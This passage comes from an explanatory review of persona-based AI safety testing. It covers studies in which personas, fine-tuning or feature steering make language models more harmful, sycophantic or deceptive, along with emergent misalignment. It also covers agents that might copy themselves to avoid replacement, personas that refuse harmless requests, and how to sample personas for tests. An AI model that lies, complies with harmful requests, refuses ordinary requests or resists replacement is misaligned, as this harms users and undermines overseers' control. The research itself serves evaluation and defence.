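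This search succeeded in 72 percent of cases for personas centred on power, 60 percent for tradition, 50 percent for security and 33 percent for stimulation, which means a desire for novelty and excitement. These figures come from GPT-4o-mini, not from the five models in the table. Each case included two opposite personas, such as one who seeks power and one who rejects it, and the team counted a case as a success if any answer was harmful. Some of the 72 percent may therefore come from personas who reject power. The rates for power and stimulation are each based on only about 75 cases, so each has a margin of error of about 10 points.

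The team also did not test the five models with ordinary personas, so part of the increase from 0.05 to 0.57 may come from playing any character with strong opinions, whatever its values.

### Personality traits in a prompt

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, changed one personality trait at a time. To lower conscientiousness, they told models such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B that they were "extremely" lazy, messy, irresponsible and so on. The models then took standard tests, with these average results:

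| Test | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| Everyday moral judgement | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| Judgements about duties | 67.0% | 62.1% |
| General knowledge | 86.2% | 82.2% |
| Changing an answer when challenged | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The paper's text reports losses of 20 to 40 points on safety tests. The averages here are taken over several wordings of the prompt, and on most tests they differ by only about 3 to 14 points between high and low conscientiousness. The exception is the last row, where the careless persona gave in to a challenge far more often than the conscientious one.

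General knowledge also fell, so the models may just have been playing someone who gets things wrong. A model that knows less about making weapons is, if anything, safer, but Fitz and colleagues also count lower scores on a test of hazardous knowledge as a loss of safety.

Carelessness does not explain all of the results. A persona with low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and anger) lowered GPT-4.1's score for everyday moral judgement by 26 points but its general knowledge score by less than 3. However, the adjectives for low agreeableness include "immoral" and "dishonest", so a model that fails a test of moral judgement while playing this character is following its instructions.

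Even an average persona changed how models described themselves. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 scored 1.33 out of 5 for psychopathy on the Short Dark Triad questionnaire. When Fitz and colleagues told it to be neither high nor low on any of the five main personality traits, it scored 2.78. It also did 3.9 points better at avoiding common falsehoods, so a darker self-description does not always come with worse results on a safety test. A model's default character is unusually nice, so almost any human persona will look dark beside it. Testers could isolate the effect of a risky trait by comparing the risky persona with a similar but ordinary one.

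The same issue affects research on agreeableness. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, studied whether agreeable personas make models sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and tested them on 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each persona responded to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement.

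In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but it was −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model. But in the same nine models, personas were on average less sycophantic than the default model, which had no persona. On a scale where 1 means always agreeing, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 without a persona and averaged 0.05 with one. More than 99 percent of its personas agreed less than the default model. This may be because a character with a job and a temperament gives the model a point of view to defend.

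An agreeable persona can therefore be worse than a disagreeable one and still better than no persona at all. The experiment has two weaknesses. Each model rated the personas' agreeableness itself, so the correlation partly measures whether the model acts in line with its own reading of a character. The messages also asked about opinions, many of which have no right answer, so agreeing is not necessarily untruthful.

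### How long the effect lasts

Most of these tests consist of one question and one answer, but a persona's influence can fade as a conversation continues. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the murderous computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 exchanges. They copied each conversation at ten points and added test questions to the copies to see how the same character would answer a harmful request early or late in the conversation.

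At first, models playing a character complied with harmful requests more often than models without a persona. They refused more of these requests as the conversations went on, approaching the default model's rate. Their personalities also became more like the default, especially when the user wanted help with tasks such as recipes or travel plans. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters' answers from the default model's had fallen by 41 percent. The researchers suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the short persona description at the beginning. Larger models stayed in character better but still drifted.

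A test with a single question may therefore overstate the danger of the same persona in a long conversation. Most people would see little of this reduction in danger, because the experiment's full conversations were longer than 99.99 percent of those in a large collection of real chats. The users in the experiment also said nothing harmful before the test question. Someone who kept reminding the model of its role, or gradually pushed it further, might make the effect last.

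### When refusing is the failure

The characters also refused harmless requests more often than the default models did. These refusals became more common when the user spent the conversation interviewing the character. In one example, Gemma 3 27B, playing a witch, at first answered a question about how to stage a massacre for a TV show but refused to answer it after 102 exchanges.

Refusal causes a different problem when a persona holds unpopular but legitimate views. Someone might ask a model to explain abortion from a religious conservative's standpoint, to understand that position or to prepare for a debate. *When Personas Become Harmful* counts it as a failure if the model refuses, has a staunch conservative argue for legal abortion, or moves from opposing same-sex marriage to demeaning gay people.

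To reduce both failures, the team trained models on rewritten answers that kept the persona's position but removed the harmful parts. They scored how faithfully each answer expressed the persona, again from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.14 when it ignored the persona, 0.79 when it followed the persona without extra training, and 0.67 after training. The training reduced its harmfulness from 0.57 to 0.25, and most answers still sounded like the persona.

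The team also trained versions with separate settings for safety and faithfulness. With both at their highest, Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 for safety and 0.68 for faithfulness. With safety still at its highest but faithfulness at its lowest, its safety score rose to 0.99 and its faithfulness score fell to 0.18, which means it lost most of the persona.

Whether a view counts as legitimate depends on who sets the standard. The team acknowledges that critics may see liberal democratic values in UNESCO's principles, but defends the principles as the broadest common ground available. A judge that applies "respect for diversity" strictly may still count some sincere religious views as harmful in themselves, which could partly explain the high rate for tradition. Three human annotators agreed with the judge on 93 percent of the answers it had labelled harmful. Because they used the same definition, their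 agreement shows that people can apply it consistently, but doesn't show whether it is fair to religious people.

Refusals also distort simulated surveys. Suppose 30 percent of a population opposes same-sex marriage, and a model refuses to answer for half of the personas who do. Among the remaining answers, opposition falls to 15 out of 85, or 18 percent. A pollster who ignored the refusals would conclude that the country was much more liberal than it is.

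### Changing the model itself

Researchers can also give a model a dark personality through fine-tuning, which changes its parameters by training it further on new examples. Lulla and colleagues trained seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to give the highest-scoring answers to questionnaires on the dark-triad traits. The smallest training set had only 36 questions.

The models then took the Short Dark Triad, which shares no questions with the training sets. Their average scores, from 1 to 5, were:

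| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Training on any one of the traits raised all three. Even the models trained on psychopathy or narcissism scored highest for Machiavellianism.

The training also changed the models' choices. In dilemmas where a harmful act does too little good to justify it, the original models accepted the harm in 22 percent of cases, while those trained on Machiavellianism accepted it in 54 percent. In a game where lying would earn the model more money at another player's expense, the original models lied in about a third of rounds, and those trained on narcissism lied in just over half.

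Lulla and colleagues argue that these changes mirror antisocial behaviour in people, but the evidence is uneven. In their human sample, test results and other measures predicted psychopathy fairly well. For narcissism, predictions for people left out of the calculation were no better than assuming everyone had an average score. The finding that narcissistic models lied most therefore has only a weak human parallel.

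Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, changed the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B while it was answering. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. To find dark-triad features, they had the model answer personality questions as a dark character and then as a kind one, and identified the features that differed most. They also searched the features' labels for words such as "narcissistic". They then amplified the features and also tried an ordinary Machiavellian persona prompt.

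| | Self-description (1–5) | Choices in 12 situations (1–5) | Unjustified harm accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% |
| Features found by comparison, amplified | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% |
| Same features, suppressed | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% |
| Features found by label, amplified | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% |
| Machiavellian prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% |

In the middle column, higher scores mean darker choices, such as reporting a colleague's mistake for personal advantage. Amplifying the features found by label made the model describe itself as darker but did not change these choices. Amplifying the features found by comparison changed both the self-descriptions and the choices. Berg and Lulla conclude that some features affect only how a model describes itself, while others also affect its choices.

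The last column complicates this conclusion. The features that supposedly changed only the model's talk also raised its acceptance of unjustified harm from 20 to 46 percent. Suppressing the dark features should have made the model kinder, but it doubled the acceptance rate. The model's answers to the dilemmas may shift under almost any disturbance. There were only ten dilemmas, each repeated five times, so changing all five answers to one dilemma moves the result by 10 points.

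Prompting changed the model's choices in the 12 situations far more than amplifying features did. The prompted model adopted an identity and made nearly every choice accordingly, so the prompt changed more than how the model described itself. Berg and Lulla suggest that prompting changes the model's stated identity, while amplifying features changes its underlying tendencies, but this seems to understate the effect of prompting.

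Deception gave the best example of a model changing how it described itself without changing how it acted. In the same kind of game that Lulla and colleagues had used, the model sent the same messages under every condition, even the Machiavellian prompt, under which it described itself as almost as manipulative as the scale allows. However, two of the 12 situations also concerned deceiving someone. Amplifying the features did not change the model's answers to those two, but the prompt must have, because the 12 answers averaged 4.83, which puts their total only two points below the maximum. Fine-tuning also made models lie more often in the game. Whether a dark persona leads to deception therefore depends on how researchers induce it and on the test they use.

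### Why one trait brings others

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, suggests why training on one trait can change others. Miles Wang and colleagues studied models that became harmful in many areas after training on narrow data, such as bad health advice or insecure code. They found a feature that was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and called it the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it in an ordinary model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model reduced them. Retraining misaligned models on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the harmful behaviour.

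One explanation is that a model treats bad behaviour as evidence of what kind of character is speaking. Suppose 5 percent of the characters a model has learned about are villains. Villains give dangerous advice 90 percent of the time, and everyone else gives it 2 percent of the time. After one piece of dangerous advice, the probability that the speaker is a villain is

0.05 × 0.90 / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 70 percent.

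The model would then predict that the speaker will lie, threaten and show no remorse, although it has seen no examples of this. Real models may not make this calculation, but training that strengthens a feature that represents villains would have a similar effect.

Prompts can also induce traits they do not name. The adjectives for low conscientiousness raised Llama 3 70B's psychopathy score from 1.33 to 3.89, although none of them describes cruelty. GPT-4.1's score rose only from 1.33 to 1.78, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

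Harmful tendencies in Llama 3.3 70B do not always increase together. Amplifying the feature that Berg and Lulla label "manipulation and control" increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness. Amplifying the one for acting without consequences increased aggression and made the model more willing to ignore bullying. Together, the three amplified features raised the score for choices by 0.77, a little less than the sum of their separate effects.

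These experiments do not show that a survey profile would have the same effect. Fine-tuning repeats extreme answers until they change the model's parameters, and amplifying a feature keeps it active throughout the answer. The personality prompts used strings of adjectives, each strengthened with "extremely". A survey record, by contrast, might contain one troubling answer among forty ordinary ones, and the respondent may have misread the question.

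Ordinary facts could weaken the effect of a troubling answer. In the example above, suppose the profile also mentions a job in home care, two children and regular church attendance, and that this combination is ten times as common among ordinary characters as among villains. The probability that the speaker is a villain then falls from 70 to 19 percent. But a model that relies on stereotypes might ignore the ordinary facts, as some models did when playing people whose opinions were unusual for their group. Testing this would require giving a model the same survey record with and without the troubling answer.

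### From answers to conduct

Nearly all of this evidence, including results from tests researchers call behavioural, comes from models' answers to written questions. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such answers are a poor guide to what AI agents will do. Agents are models connected to software that lets them use tools and carry out multi-step tasks.

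The paper compares two situations. In the first, a model has to say whether it would copy itself to avoid being replaced, and the question states the moral issue and offers two answers. In the second, an agent working in an office computer system might have to work out from emails, chat messages and files that a replacement is coming, and nobody would list its options. The agent could also reach a harmful result through many steps that each look innocent, and its memory and earlier mistakes could affect what it does next.

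Some of the evidence they cite supports this argument directly. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models acting as agents often carried out harmful requests that they refused in an ordinary chat. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a misaligned model standard safety training, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence is less relevant, such as the finding that a model answers more factual questions correctly with tools. This shows that the model has become more capable, but not that it misreported its values.

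A questionnaire could also get the level of risk wrong and still rank personas correctly. Suppose three personas choose the harmful option in 1, 2 and 3 percent of written questions but take harmful actions in 10, 20 and 30 percent of agentic tasks. The questionnaire would understate the danger tenfold, but a tester could use it to find the worst persona. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and it concerns models in general, so it does not show whether questionnaires rank personas correctly.

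*Exploring the value-action gap* (Lakerveld, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied a smaller step from values to actions. Lakerveld wrote 12 personas using ten themes from the World Values Survey, such as religion, trust and national pride. Six open models had to rate their agreement with a value in a given situation and, across 616 dilemmas, choose between three actions that followed the value and three that went against it. The distance between the two answers could range from 0 to 2.

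| | No persona | Moderate | Extreme | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Personas generally narrowed the gap between values and actions. They helped least when their values were mixed, such as belief in God and support for abortion. With GPT-OSS 20B, mixed personas widened the gap.

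The moderate personas did best partly because they avoided strong answers. Suppose the six options are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and a persona picks one of the two middle options (−0.2 or 0.2) at random for each question. The average distance between its value and its action is only 0.2, even though the two contradict each other half the time. On a measure that counts only whether the value and the action point in the same direction, moderate personas did no better than the model without a persona, and sometimes did worse.

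A small gap may also be unrealistic. People who care about the climate still fly on holiday, so a persona that always acted on its values would be more consistent than the person it represents. Lakerveld had no human answers to the same dilemmas, so the study cannot show how large the gap should be. The actions it measured were also multiple-choice answers, as in the research on dark traits.

To test conduct directly, researchers would give an agent a mailbox, a budget or other tools in a closed test environment and record what it does. They could measure the effect of one risky answer by running the agent with two personas that differ only in that answer. If harmful actions are rare, this would take many runs. Reliably detecting an increase in the rate of harmful actions from 1 to 2 percent would take about 2,300 runs with each persona.

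## Choosing personas for a safety test

Detecting a small increase in harmful actions can take thousands of runs with each persona, so testers can afford only a limited number of personas. Which ones they should choose depends on what they want to know:

- how often the system fails across all its users
- how often it fails for a particular group
- whether any kind of person makes it fail badly

To estimate the overall rate, testers need a sample that matches the system's users or that they can reweight to match. To estimate a group's rate, they need many personas typical of that group. To look for severe failures, they need as many different kinds of people as possible, and it hardly matters how common each kind is.

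Suppose that 1 percent of a chatbot's users have a certain trait, and that each user has one conversation. The chatbot fails in 20 percent of conversations with these users and in 0.1 percent of conversations with everyone else. The overall failure rate is

0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.3 percent,

and two thirds of the failures fall on the 1 percent of users with the trait. The company could truthfully report that its chatbot works properly 99.7 percent of the time, even though it fails one in five of these users.

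A representative sample of 100 personas has a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including nobody with the trait. Even when the sample includes someone with the trait, the chatbot may not fail, so its chance of getting through all 100 conversations without a failure is higher, at 74 percent.

Testers can instead pick the personas most likely to trigger failures. They will find more failures, but the share of tests that fail will be higher than the failure rate in normal use. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies AI models for code, therefore scores each way of choosing tests on both how many failures it finds and how accurately it estimates the failure rate.

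OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 150,000 people in a service with 100 million weekly users. Because these conversations are a small share of traffic, OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. These figures are useful for comparing the two versions, but the 9 percent failure rate does not apply to suicidal users in general, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong.

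### Matching the users instead of the public

Survey weights make a sample match a country's adults, but many adults never use the system that testers want to examine. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 49 percent of US adults use chatbots, and that far more young people than old people turn to them for emotional support. The table combines Pew's figures with a rough age breakdown of US adults to estimate who these users are:

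| Age | Share of adults (approximate) | Use chatbots | Use them for emotional support | Share of emotional-support users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 66% | 20% | 41% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 61% | 13% | 44% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 42% | 4% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 23% | 2% | 5% |

For a test of emotional support, a sample that matched the census would contain almost five times as many people aged 65 and over as it should, and half as many people under 30.

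The right mix of personas also changes over time. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of people aged 65 and over who use ChatGPT rose from 4 percent in 2023 to 19 percent in 2026. Assuming the population's age breakdown was the same in both years, their share of ChatGPT's adult US users roughly doubled, from 5 to 10 percent.

Testers also cannot assume that users in one country resemble those in another. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries about using AI for emotional support. In the United Kingdom, 59 percent of participants used it this way, compared with about 20 percent in France, Germany and the Netherlands. The users were mostly aged 25 to 44 and highly educated, but in Germany high-school graduates were more common among users than among non-users.

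A company can take its users' ages and countries from its own records, but it rarely knows which users are paranoid or manipulative. Outside testers usually have no access to those records. If a survey asked about both chatbot use and a trait such as paranoia, they can keep only the respondents who use chatbots, along with their survey weights. They also have to decide whether to count users or conversations, because some people use chatbots far more than others.

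### Sampling a rare group

Stratified sampling divides a population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate sample from each. Testers can then include many people from a small group and correct for this afterwards.

Suppose that testers can afford 500 personas for the chatbot in the example, with one conversation each. The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate misses the true figure through chance. For a failure rate p measured with n personas, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Three ways of dividing the personas give these results:

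| Division | With the trait | Without it | Standard error for the group with the trait | Standard error for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 5 | 495 | 18 points | 0.23 points |
| Even | 250 | 250 | 2.5 points | 0.20 points |
| Best for the overall rate | 57 | 443 | 5.3 points | 0.16 points |

With only five personas from the group, a true failure rate of 20 percent would produce no failures in a third of tests. With 250 personas, the estimated failure rate would usually fall between 15 and 25 percent.

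The raw results of an even split exaggerate the overall rate. If the chatbot fails with 50 of the 250 personas who have the trait and none of the others, it has failed in 10 percent of the tests, over 30 times the true overall rate. Testers correct for this by weighting each group's failure rate by its share of users:

estimated overall rate = Σ (group's share of users) × (failures in the group / personas tested from the group).

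Here that gives 0.01 × 50/250 + 0.99 × 0/250, or 0.2 percent. If the chatbot had also failed with one persona without the trait, the estimate would have tripled to 0.6 percent, because the 250 personas without the trait represent 99 percent of users.

For this reason, an even split is not the best way to estimate the overall rate. The standard error is smallest when the number of personas from each group is proportional to

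(group's share of users) × √(p(1 − p)),

where the second factor is the standard deviation of the results in that group. This comes to 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for people with the trait and 0.99 × 0.032 = 0.031 for everyone else. The group with the trait should therefore get about 11 percent of the personas, or 57. It gets more than its five because its results vary more, but far fewer than 250 because it makes up so little of the total.

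A representative sample would need more than 1,000 personas to match the precision of this split. Even so, a standard error of 0.16 points is large compared with a rate of 0.3 percent. Reducing it to 0.03 points would take about 14,000 personas with the best split and 29,000 with a representative one. Estimating a low overall rate takes many personas under any design, whereas a few hundred are enough to discover that one group has a serious problem.

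Testers need some idea of the failure rates to find the best split, so they may have to run a small pilot first. They also need to know which traits are related to failures. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) explains that stratification gains little when the strata are only weakly related to failures. If the chatbot fails equally often with every age group, dividing personas by age will not help. Mislabelled records cause a similar problem. If 69 percent of reports of a trait are false, as in the earlier rare-trait example, the measured failure rate for the group would fall from 20 to about 6 percent.

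Some researchers keep their representative and enriched samples apart. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, calculates every rate from a proportional sample of 1,227 messages. Only 40 of the usable messages required the model to remember something from earlier, so the team found another 364 to compare models on memory, but never uses them to estimate how common such messages are. Researchers can also combine the samples if they weight them correctly. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), which studies expressions of grievance, makes claims about a population only from a random sample or a sample reweighted to match a stated population.

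### When the system never fails

Even if no test fails, the true failure rate may be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an approximate 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate.

If the chatbot passes all tests with 100 representative personas, its overall failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, ten times the true rate in the example. The test provides even less evidence about the group with the trait, since the sample probably included no more than two of its members. To show that the failure rate in this group is below 1 percent, testers would need to test about 300 of its members without a failure. A representative sample would need 30,000 personas to include that many.

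The upper limit testers need on the failure rate depends on how widely people use the system. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make unlikely outputs almost certain to occur. Passing 3,000 tests lowers the limit to 0.1 percent, which would still allow 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

### Density matching and support coverage

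Density matching means choosing personas so that each type appears as often as it does in the population. Support coverage means choosing them so that every type is represented, however rare. With 100 personas, density matching would include about one with a trait that 1 percent of people have. Support coverage would deliberately include at least one, along with personas that have even rarer traits.

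Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue for support coverage in *Persona Generators*. They say that unusual users often cause the most serious failures, and that density matching is insensitive to these users because they make up so little of the population. A product that works for a matched sample may therefore seem more robust than it is. This is a good argument for using coverage to search for failures, but not for using it to estimate how often they happen.

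Asking a model for diverse personas tends to produce a crowd of agreeable, stereotypical people. The team therefore developed a program that spreads personas out deliberately. Its input is a short description of a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a few traits on which people should differ. It works in two stages:

1. It places each persona somewhere on the scale for each trait, so that the whole set is spread out.
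2. It has a language model, Gemma 3 27B, turn each position into a full description of a person.

To improve the program, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and the versions with the best scores survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote 50 questionnaires for the scoring, on subjects that ranged from conspiracy theories to job losses caused by AI in 2035. Gemma answered each questionnaire as 25 different personas. The researchers averaged each persona's answers for each trait, which gave it a position in a space with usually two or three dimensions. They then measured the spread of these positions in six ways:

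- Coverage is the share of random points in the space that lie close to at least one persona.
- Convex hull volume is the size of the smallest shape without dents that contains all the personas.
- Minimum distance is the gap between the two most similar personas.
- Average distance is the mean gap between all pairs of personas.
- Dispersion is the radius of the largest empty region, so lower is better.
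- KL divergence measures how far the personas are from an even spread, and lower is again better.

Any one of these measures can be misleading on its own. A few personas at the corners of the space would give a large hull volume but leave the middle empty, which the coverage and dispersion scores would reveal.

After 500 rounds, the best programs used a mathematical sequence to place personas evenly instead of leaving the placement to the model. Many wrote in the first person and described people's beliefs and how they make decisions, rather than their childhood memories. One persona, Elias, is a former electrician who lost his work to automation and sees every new use of AI as a threat.

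Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas from the best program with 100 from each of four alternatives. The first is Nemotron Personas, a set of 100,000 personas that match US demographic statistics. The second, "Diversity Prompting", is a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when given the same goal. The other two are the standard persona program from Concordia, the team's simulation software, and a prompt containing only a name. The first column of results shows coverage on ten new questionnaires, and the other columns show how the personas' answers to a personality test compare with those of 1,000 real people.

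| Method | Possible answers covered | Human answers covered | Personas within the human range | KL divergence from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 59% | 62.9% | 98% | 0.99 |
| Diversity Prompting | 52% | 54.1% | 100% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas | 31% | 51.5% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Concordia program | 42% | 44.0% | 100% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 23% | 28.1% | 100% | 5.03 |

The evolved program had the widest coverage in both tests, and its personas also matched the human distribution of personality traits most closely. This is surprising because its goal was an even spread, while most people's personalities lie near the middle. The likely reason is that Gemma's answers cluster too tightly when it plays ordinary personas, and spreading the personas out partly offsets this. If the simulator reproduced human variety properly, an even spread would probably do worse than a matched sample.

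The comparison does not show that density matching fails when done well, because Nemotron matches people's demographics and the test measured personality. The 1,000 humans were volunteers who took an online personality test, so they are not a random sample of any population. Even the best program missed a good deal of the human answers, while real people from outside the comparison group covered about 91 percent of them.

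Paglieri and colleagues also had personas react to two imaginary products, a meal delivery service and an AI assistant for people moving to London. A model listed the problems the personas raised, and the team pooled these across all methods. With 25 personas at a time, the evolved program found 77 percent of the problems with the meal service and 79 percent of those with the assistant. Nemotron found 71 and 54 percent, and Diversity Prompting found 74 percent for both. The evolved personas raised some problems that ordinary ones had missed, such as older customers needing to order by landline.

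This is the closest the paper comes to a safety test, and it supports using varied personas to look for problems. But for the meal service, the advantage over Diversity Prompting was within the margin of error, and Nemotron's American personas were a poor fit for a move to London. The percentages also exclude any problem that no method found. Complaints about a delivery service are much milder than the failures safety testers worry about most.

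The personas also cover only the traits that someone thought to include. If nobody lists delusions, the program is unlikely to produce a deluded user. Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical, because 20 yes-or-no traits have 1,048,576 combinations. Testers can instead make sure that every pair of traits appears in all four possible ways, which takes only eight carefully chosen personas for 20 traits. This catches failures that depend on two traits together, such as depression and recent job loss, but may miss those that depend on three.

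### Resampling a covering set

Paglieri and colleagues say that once a set of personas covers everyone, researchers can always resample it to match any population. This is right in principle, because researchers can weight personas as pollsters weight respondents. Suppose 1 percent of the population has a trait, and half of a set of 500 personas have it. Each persona with the trait would have a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each persona without it a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If researchers drew personas in proportion to these weights, about 1 percent of the sample would have the trait.

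It is hard to know what share of the population has a given trait. Estimates of psychopathy range from 1.2 to 4.5 percent of adults, depending on the measure. If psychopathy were the trait in the example, the same test results would give an overall failure rate of 0.34 percent with the lower estimate and 1.0 percent with the higher one. For a trait that a model invented and no survey has measured, testers would have to guess the share.

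Correctly weighting a combination of two traits requires a survey that measured both in the same people. If 1 percent of users are suicidal and 1 percent have delusions, the share who are suicidal and have delusions could be anywhere from 0 to 1 percent.

*Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* uses such data to resample a large pool of personas so that their scores on the five main personality traits match those of real people. The resulting set may still have the wrong proportion of personas who own guns or hear voices.

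Resampling also cannot add variety within a type. If only one of 25 personas has a given trait, testers can reduce her weight from 4 to 1 percent, but she is still the only persona representing people with that trait. One persona of each type is enough to start looking for failures, but estimating a group's failure rate requires a proper sample of that group.

### Why more personas do not correct a biased simulator

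All these calculations assume that the simulated users behave like real ones. If the model plays people with the trait too mildly, the chatbot might fail in only 5 percent of their conversations instead of 20 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval would then run from about 2 to 8 percent with 250 such personas, and from 4.7 to 5.3 percent with 25,000. The larger test would cost a hundred times as much and make the wrong estimate look more certain.

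*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to avoid this false precision. In its example, 40 percent of real people would answer yes, but the model's simulated people answer yes 60 percent of the time. Once the sample reaches about 18 simulated answers, the confidence interval no longer contains the true 40 percent.

Their method uses questions that real people have already answered. Researchers increase the number of simulated answers to these questions, stop before the confidence intervals miss the human results too often, and use that number for a new question. If the number is 40, they should report the uncertainty that comes with 40 simulated answers, even if they could generate a million. This works only if the new question resembles the old ones, and there may be few human results to start from for rare, vulnerable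 users.

Tests of AI customer service agents show how large the bias can be. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people, but up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. The simulated customers were too polite and cooperative, and they gave the agent more information than real people did. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for humans. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

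The bias also varies between simulators and between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate rose from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. The paper also compared simulated results with those of real US participants across six levels of task difficulty. The average gap was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Testers therefore cannot use the error measured for one group to correct the results for another.

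Customers returning a parcel are very different from people in a crisis, so these numbers do not apply directly to safety tests. But a simulated user who calmly explains his suicidal thoughts in the first message is probably easier to help than someone who hints at them after an hour.

Testers can measure the bias by giving some real people the same test. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that a reliable estimate requires enough human data that testers may do just as well using that data alone. Collecting enough data is especially hard for rare groups. Measuring the chatbot's real failure rate with a standard error of 5 points would take 64 users with the trait, and finding them at random would mean screening about 6,400 people. It would also be wrong to expose suicidal people to a chatbot to see whether it fails them. In such cases, testers can ask clinicians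 whether the simulated users are realistic, though this does not correct the failure rate.

### Sampling runs and situations

A chatbot can respond differently each time it receives the same message, so testers need several conversations per persona. With only one each, a failure rate of 20 percent could mean that the chatbot fails every persona in a fifth of conversations, or that it always fails a fifth of the personas and never the rest. Developers would want to know which, because in the second case they could look for what those personas have in common.

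Repeated conversations with one persona tend to have similar results, so they contain less information than the same number of conversations with different personas. If testers have m conversations with each persona, the equivalent number of independent tests is

total conversations / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same persona. With 50 personas, ten conversations each and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 conversations are worth only about 91 independent tests. If none of them fails, the upper limit is 3/91, or 3.3 percent, instead of the 0.6 percent that 500 independent tests would give. Testers who want a failure rate for a population should therefore usually add personas before adding runs.

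Testers need to sample situations too, because people behave differently in different settings, as Harry and Feng argue. The same person might ask a chatbot for a recipe at noon and, at three in the morning, ask whether her family is poisoning her. If 500 personas all begin with the same message, the test covers only one way of opening a conversation. To estimate a failure rate, testers should choose topics and conversation lengths in proportion to how often they occur in real use. To find severe failures, they should deliberately include unusual situations.

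Some failures are so rare that repeating a conversation thousands of times may never produce one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that monitors unfinished responses, devotes more computing to those that seem to be heading towards a failure, and uses weights to correct for this uneven allocation. It estimates the model's chance of failing in a given conversation more efficiently than plain repetition, but testers still have to choose whose conversations to examine.

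### Designing and reporting the sample

A test can follow these steps:

1. Decide whether the aim is an overall rate, a group's rate or a search for severe failures. Define the users and whether to count people or conversations.
2. List the traits and situations that might cause failures. Record where each trait's share of users comes from, and mark the shares that are guesses.
3. Divide the personas to suit the aim. If there are several aims, use a separate sample for each or keep the weights needed to combine them.
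4. Keep the tested system fixed while the personas vary, as Li and colleagues do in *MatrAIx*. Choose the number of runs in advance.
5. Repeat part of the test with a second simulator and, where it is safe, with real people.
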